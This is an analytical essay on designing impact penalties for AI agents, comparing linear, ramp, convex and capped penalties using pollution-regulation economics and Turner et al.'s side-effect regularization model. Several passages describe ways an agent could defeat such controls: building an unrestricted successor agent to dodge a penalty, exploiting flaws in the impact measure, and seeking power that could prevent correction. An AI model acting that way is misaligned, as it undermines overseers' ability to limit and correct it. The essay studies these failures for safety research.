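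The ramp also leaves the agent some incentive to go right up to the boundary. If the agent can choose any impact and each unit brings 0.02 of utility, it stops at exactly 5, where the ramp begins. That is safe if the designer was right to rule out harm below 5, but if harm begins at 4.5, the agent causes it. If each unit brings more than 0.1, the agent keeps increasing its impact all the way up the ramp, and past 15 the penalty no longer restrains it.

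A bell-shaped belief about the danger point removes the corner at 5. If the standard deviation is 3 and the agent gains 0.02 of utility per unit, it stops at about 4.2, where the designer puts the chance of harm at 2.6%. But the curve is convex only up to its middle, at 10. Beyond that, each unit adds less expected harm than the one before, because the harm has probably already happened.

No penalty that rises and then levels off can be convex throughout, so a single event with a fixed loss never justifies a penalty that is convex at every level of impact. Harm that gets worse with impact does. Suppose each unit beyond the danger point does harm worth h. With the danger point equally likely to lie anywhere from 5 to 15, the expected harm is

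- zero up to an impact of 5,
- h · (I − 5)²/20 from 5 to 15,
- h · (I − 10) above 15.

This curve is convex and has no corners. With h = 0.2, the deduction is 0.16 for C and 18 for K, and the agent again chooses B. The expected harm is convex for any belief about the danger point, because its slope at I is h · F(I), where F(I) is the probability that the danger point lies below I, and this probability can't fall as I rises.

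### When a limit beats a price

Economists have studied a similar choice in pollution control, where a government can tax each unit of emissions or set a limit. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which works better when the planner doesn't know exactly what it costs a producer to comply. A linear impact penalty corresponds to the tax, a hard cap on impact to the limit, and the utility the agent gives up by holding back to the producer's unknown cost.

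Weitzman assumed that costs and benefits are roughly quadratic near the best level. Translated into impact, his formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is

σ² · (c − b) / (2c²)

where b is how much the harm from one more unit grows with each unit of impact, c is how much the utility from one more unit shrinks, and σ is the standard deviation of the designer's error about that utility. The limit is better if b is greater than c, which means that harm curves more sharply than utility.

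For example, suppose the designer expects one more unit of impact, at an impact of 5, to add 0.10 of utility and cause 0.10 of harm. The designer can deduct 0.10 per unit or set a cap at 5. The true utility per unit is equally likely to be 0.04 higher or lower than expected, and c is 0.02.

| Growth in harm per unit (b) | Best impact | Impact under the price | Impact under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
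| 0.01 | 3.67 or 6.33 | 3 or 7 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 4.33 or 5.67 | 3 or 7 | 5 |

In the first row, the price misses the best impact by 0.67 units and the cap misses it by 1.33. In the second row, the price misses by 1.33 and the cap by 0.67.

A known danger point is an extreme case of sharply curving harm. One of Weitzman's examples is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Near such a point, even a small error in the quantity can do serious harm, so a limit is better.

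A price also works badly when c is close to zero, because a tiny error in the price then causes a huge change in behaviour, as it did for the earlier agent with constant returns. Weitzman thought a price could be a disastrous choice far more often than a limit could. He expected many planners who are also unsure about the curvature to prefer limits as protection against very bad mistakes.

Uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in the formula. If it is unrelated to the uncertainty about utility, it hurts both methods equally. But if impact tends to do more harm when it is also more useful to the agent, the comparison shifts in favor of the cap. In the first row of the table, the two methods perform equally well if the harm per unit is 0.01 higher whenever the utility per unit is 0.04 higher, and the cap does better if the link is any stronger.

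### Charging for expected harm

Weitzman compared only a single price with a single limit because both are simple and familiar, and he acknowledged that there was no theoretical reason to stop there. In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), he looked for the best payment schedule of any form. When the extra cost and extra benefit of each unit change at a constant rate, the best schedule combines a price with a quadratic penalty for departing from a target. If the uncertainties are independent, the weight on the quadratic part equals the curvature of the benefits.

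In the example with b = 0.01, the penalty deducts 0.10 for an extra unit at an impact of 5, and this rate rises by 0.01 with each unit of impact. The agent then stops at the best impact in each case, 3.67 or 6.33. This supports a strictly convex penalty if the harm from each extra unit rises steadily.

In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argued that the case for limits depends on unnecessarily restricting the tax to a single rate. The state could instead publish a table of taxes that rise with emissions, as it does for income. If the state doesn't know the exact harm, the tax at each level of emissions should equal the expected harm.

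In their proof, Kaplow and Shavell imagine a benevolent dictator who knows the firm's costs but is as uncertain about harm as the state is. The dictator would minimize the firm's cost plus the expected harm. A firm that pays the expected harm as a tax minimizes the same sum, so it makes the same choice, and the state doesn't need to know its costs. No other scheme can do better without more information about harm. They describe a limit, which is a cutoff, as a tax that is zero up to a certain quantity and prohibitive above it. They expected a limit to do substantially worse than a tax equal to expected harm because it differs so much from that harm.

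The proof also explains why the best cap is hard to find, even though it is only one number. In the five-plan table, any cap from 4 to just below 9 leads the agent to choose B, as the ramp does. Suppose the agent also has a second task, in which A has a utility of 0.10, B 0.30 and C 0.80. The ramp gives C a score of 0.40 and B 0.30, so the agent chooses C. A cap below 9 rules C out, but a cap of 9 or more makes the agent choose C in the first task too. To choose the best single cap, the designer therefore has to know how often each kind of task comes up, whereas the ramp requires only a belief about harm.

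A regulator can also use a graded charge to learn how much a firm values emitting more. If the firm stops where the tax is 0.10 per unit, another unit is worth about 0.10 to it. The regulator can't learn this from a firm that simply emits up to a limit. Kaplow and Shavell add that a firm may behave strategically if it expects the regulator to adjust the tax, and an AI agent that understood how its designer chose the penalty might do the same.

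Kaplow and Shavell rejected the common view that uncertainty about harm favours limits. An expected-harm charge already includes the possibility of a very large harm, as long as the regulator has thought of it. If there is a 1% chance that the loss in the ramp example is 100 instead of 1, the expected loss is 1.99, and the ramp should be almost twice as steep. A designer who overlooks that possibility charges only about half the expected loss.

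*Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* (2010) applies the same principle to carbon emissions. Each extra unit of emissions is expected to do more damage than the last, so a tax rate that rises with that damage is better than a flat one.

### Where the analogy with pollution breaks down

A pollution regulator can measure emissions and study their effects on health. The designer of an impact penalty usually can't estimate harm this way, because the penalty is meant to cover side effects that nobody has foreseen. The curve F may therefore be little more than a guess, and the proof shows only that the penalty is best for that guess.

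The measured quantity may also be a poor guide to harm. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, pointed out that a tax can't reflect every variable that affects expected harm, so it gives imperfect incentives. Liability avoids this by making people pay for the harm they actually cause, but some of them are never sued. For an AI agent, the equivalent of liability would be a deduction after the harm occurs, which would require the designer to recognize the harm. After a catastrophe, the deduction would come too late.

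Lindner and colleagues argue that current impact measures still need some notion of which impacts are good or bad. Naiff and Goel illustrate the problem with an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone would have a trivial impact by comparison. Expected harm wouldn't rise with such a measure, so no penalty that rises with the measure could match the expected harm.

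Knowing the average harm at each level of impact wouldn't be enough, because the agent doesn't pick an average plan. Suppose a new plan has the same impact as B, a utility of 0.72 and a hidden harm of 1. Whatever the penalty's shape, it deducts the same amount from both plans, so the agent chooses the harmful one for an extra 0.02 of utility. If most plans with an impact of 4 are harmless, the expected-harm curve will be close to zero there and won't alert the designer to the harmful one.

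An agent may also be able to change what the measure records. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent could get around a penalty on gains in its own abilities by building a second, unrestricted agent, because the measure covers only what the first agent can do. They report that this doesn't get around a penalty on losses of ability, so a measure like AUP, which counts both gains and losses, is only partly vulnerable.

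Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumes that the firm's costs are real costs to society and are unrelated to harm. An AI agent's utility comes from a reward that may be wrong, so high utility and high harm can go together, as they do in plan K. Under Weitzman's formula, such a correlation favours a limit. Kaplow and Shavell say that the best tax would then differ somewhat from expected harm but would still beat a limit. But the state would need to know how costs and harm are related to design that tax, and an AI designer would likewise need to know how the reward is wrong.

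### Deriving a penalty from an unknown objective

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) start from uncertainty about the objective rather than about a danger point. In their model, a person knows the true reward function and an AI assistant doesn't. At each step, the person reveals it with a fixed probability p, after which the assistant pursues it as well as possible. They ask what the assistant should do until then, and compare it to an Uber driver without a passenger, who might wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

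The assistant should balance two things: the reward it expects now, averaged over the objectives it considers possible, and its ability to achieve those objectives later. Turner and colleagues proved that it does best by maximizing

(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

at each step, with future steps discounted by an extra factor of 1 − p. Here R̄(s) is the average reward in state s, and V̄(s) is the average of the most it could collect from s under each possible objective.

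Dividing by 1 − p doesn't change which behaviour is best. Neither does subtracting the value that a fixed default policy would have preserved, because the assistant can't affect that value. The result has the form of an impact penalty:

R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p)) · (V̄(s′) − V̄(s))

where s′ is the baseline state under the default policy. If p is 0.1, the penalty weight is 0.11, and if p is 0.5, it is 1. An assistant that expects a correction soon should therefore give up more reward now to keep its options open. The weight comes from the chance of a correction, unlike the Bayesian reading of the weight, which depends on how far the designer trusts the reward.

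This penalty is linear in the average loss of attainable value, starting from the first unit of loss. Attainable value is already in units of reward, so no separate step is needed to convert measured impact into harm. The result doesn't establish that a penalty should be linear in some other measure, such as the number of broken vases.

The derivation doesn't support AUP's absolute value, either. In the earlier example with three goals, where AUP measures an impact of 0.2, the derived penalty is 0 because the gain in one goal cancels the loss in another. If all three values rose, the assistant would receive a bonus, whereas AUP would penalize it to discourage it from gaining power. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own power might prevent people from correcting it. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that the correction always arrives.

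They tested AUP by this standard in two of the small grids from *Conservative Agency*, with a correction after 10 steps and 1,000 random reward functions as possible true objectives. In Options, the AUP agent did better than an agent with no penalty on 78% of these functions. In Damage, it did better on only 49%, and they were unsure why. An agent whose penalty left out the absolute value behaved exactly like the AUP agent in both grids, so the tests can't show which version is better.

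Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't derived any existing method from their model, and they called choosing a baseline and a way to count gains "more of an art than a science".

### A linear penalty with a separate hard cap

A designer can also use a linear penalty below a limit and forbid everything above it. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, noted that a price combined with limits on quantity must do better than either alone, because each is a special case of the combination. He traced the idea to Marc Roberts and Michael Spence (1976). Strictly, the argument guarantees only that the best combination is at least as good, and the designer still has to find it.

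With utility between 0 and 1, a linear penalty already keeps the agent's impact below R, so a separate cap can change the agent's choice only if it is lower than R. The cap matters more if utility can go outside that range. When the designer multiplied every utility in the five-plan table by 100, the agent with the I/10 penalty switched to plan K. With an added cap at 15, it would have chosen plan C instead.

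The cap can also lead the agent to choose useful plans that it would skip under a linear penalty. In the four-plan example, the linear agent never chose the middle plan. A cap at 60 rules out the large plan, and the agent chooses the middle one once R is above 980.

The linear part gives the agent a reason to stay below the cap. In the two tasks that no single cap could handle, a linear penalty with any R between 15 and 50 leads the agent to choose B in the first task and C in the second, and a cap at 15 allows both choices. If the designer sets R too high, the linear part becomes too weak and the agent goes up to the cap again. If the cap is a finite cutoff, the linear part still restrains an agent that has passed it by bad luck.

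Compared with the ramp, the combination penalizes small effects from the start. The chore with a utility of 0.05 and an impact of 1 is worth doing only if R is above 20. A designer confident that small effects are harmless could add a cap to the ramp instead. A cap at 15 would begin to restrain the agent where the ramp levels off.

A cap doesn't protect against errors in the impact measure if it and the rest of the penalty use the same measure. With R = 20 and a cap at 15, the agent chooses B, which scores 0.50. If a flaw in the measure gives K an impact of 9 instead of 100, K is under the cap and scores 0.55, so the agent chooses K.
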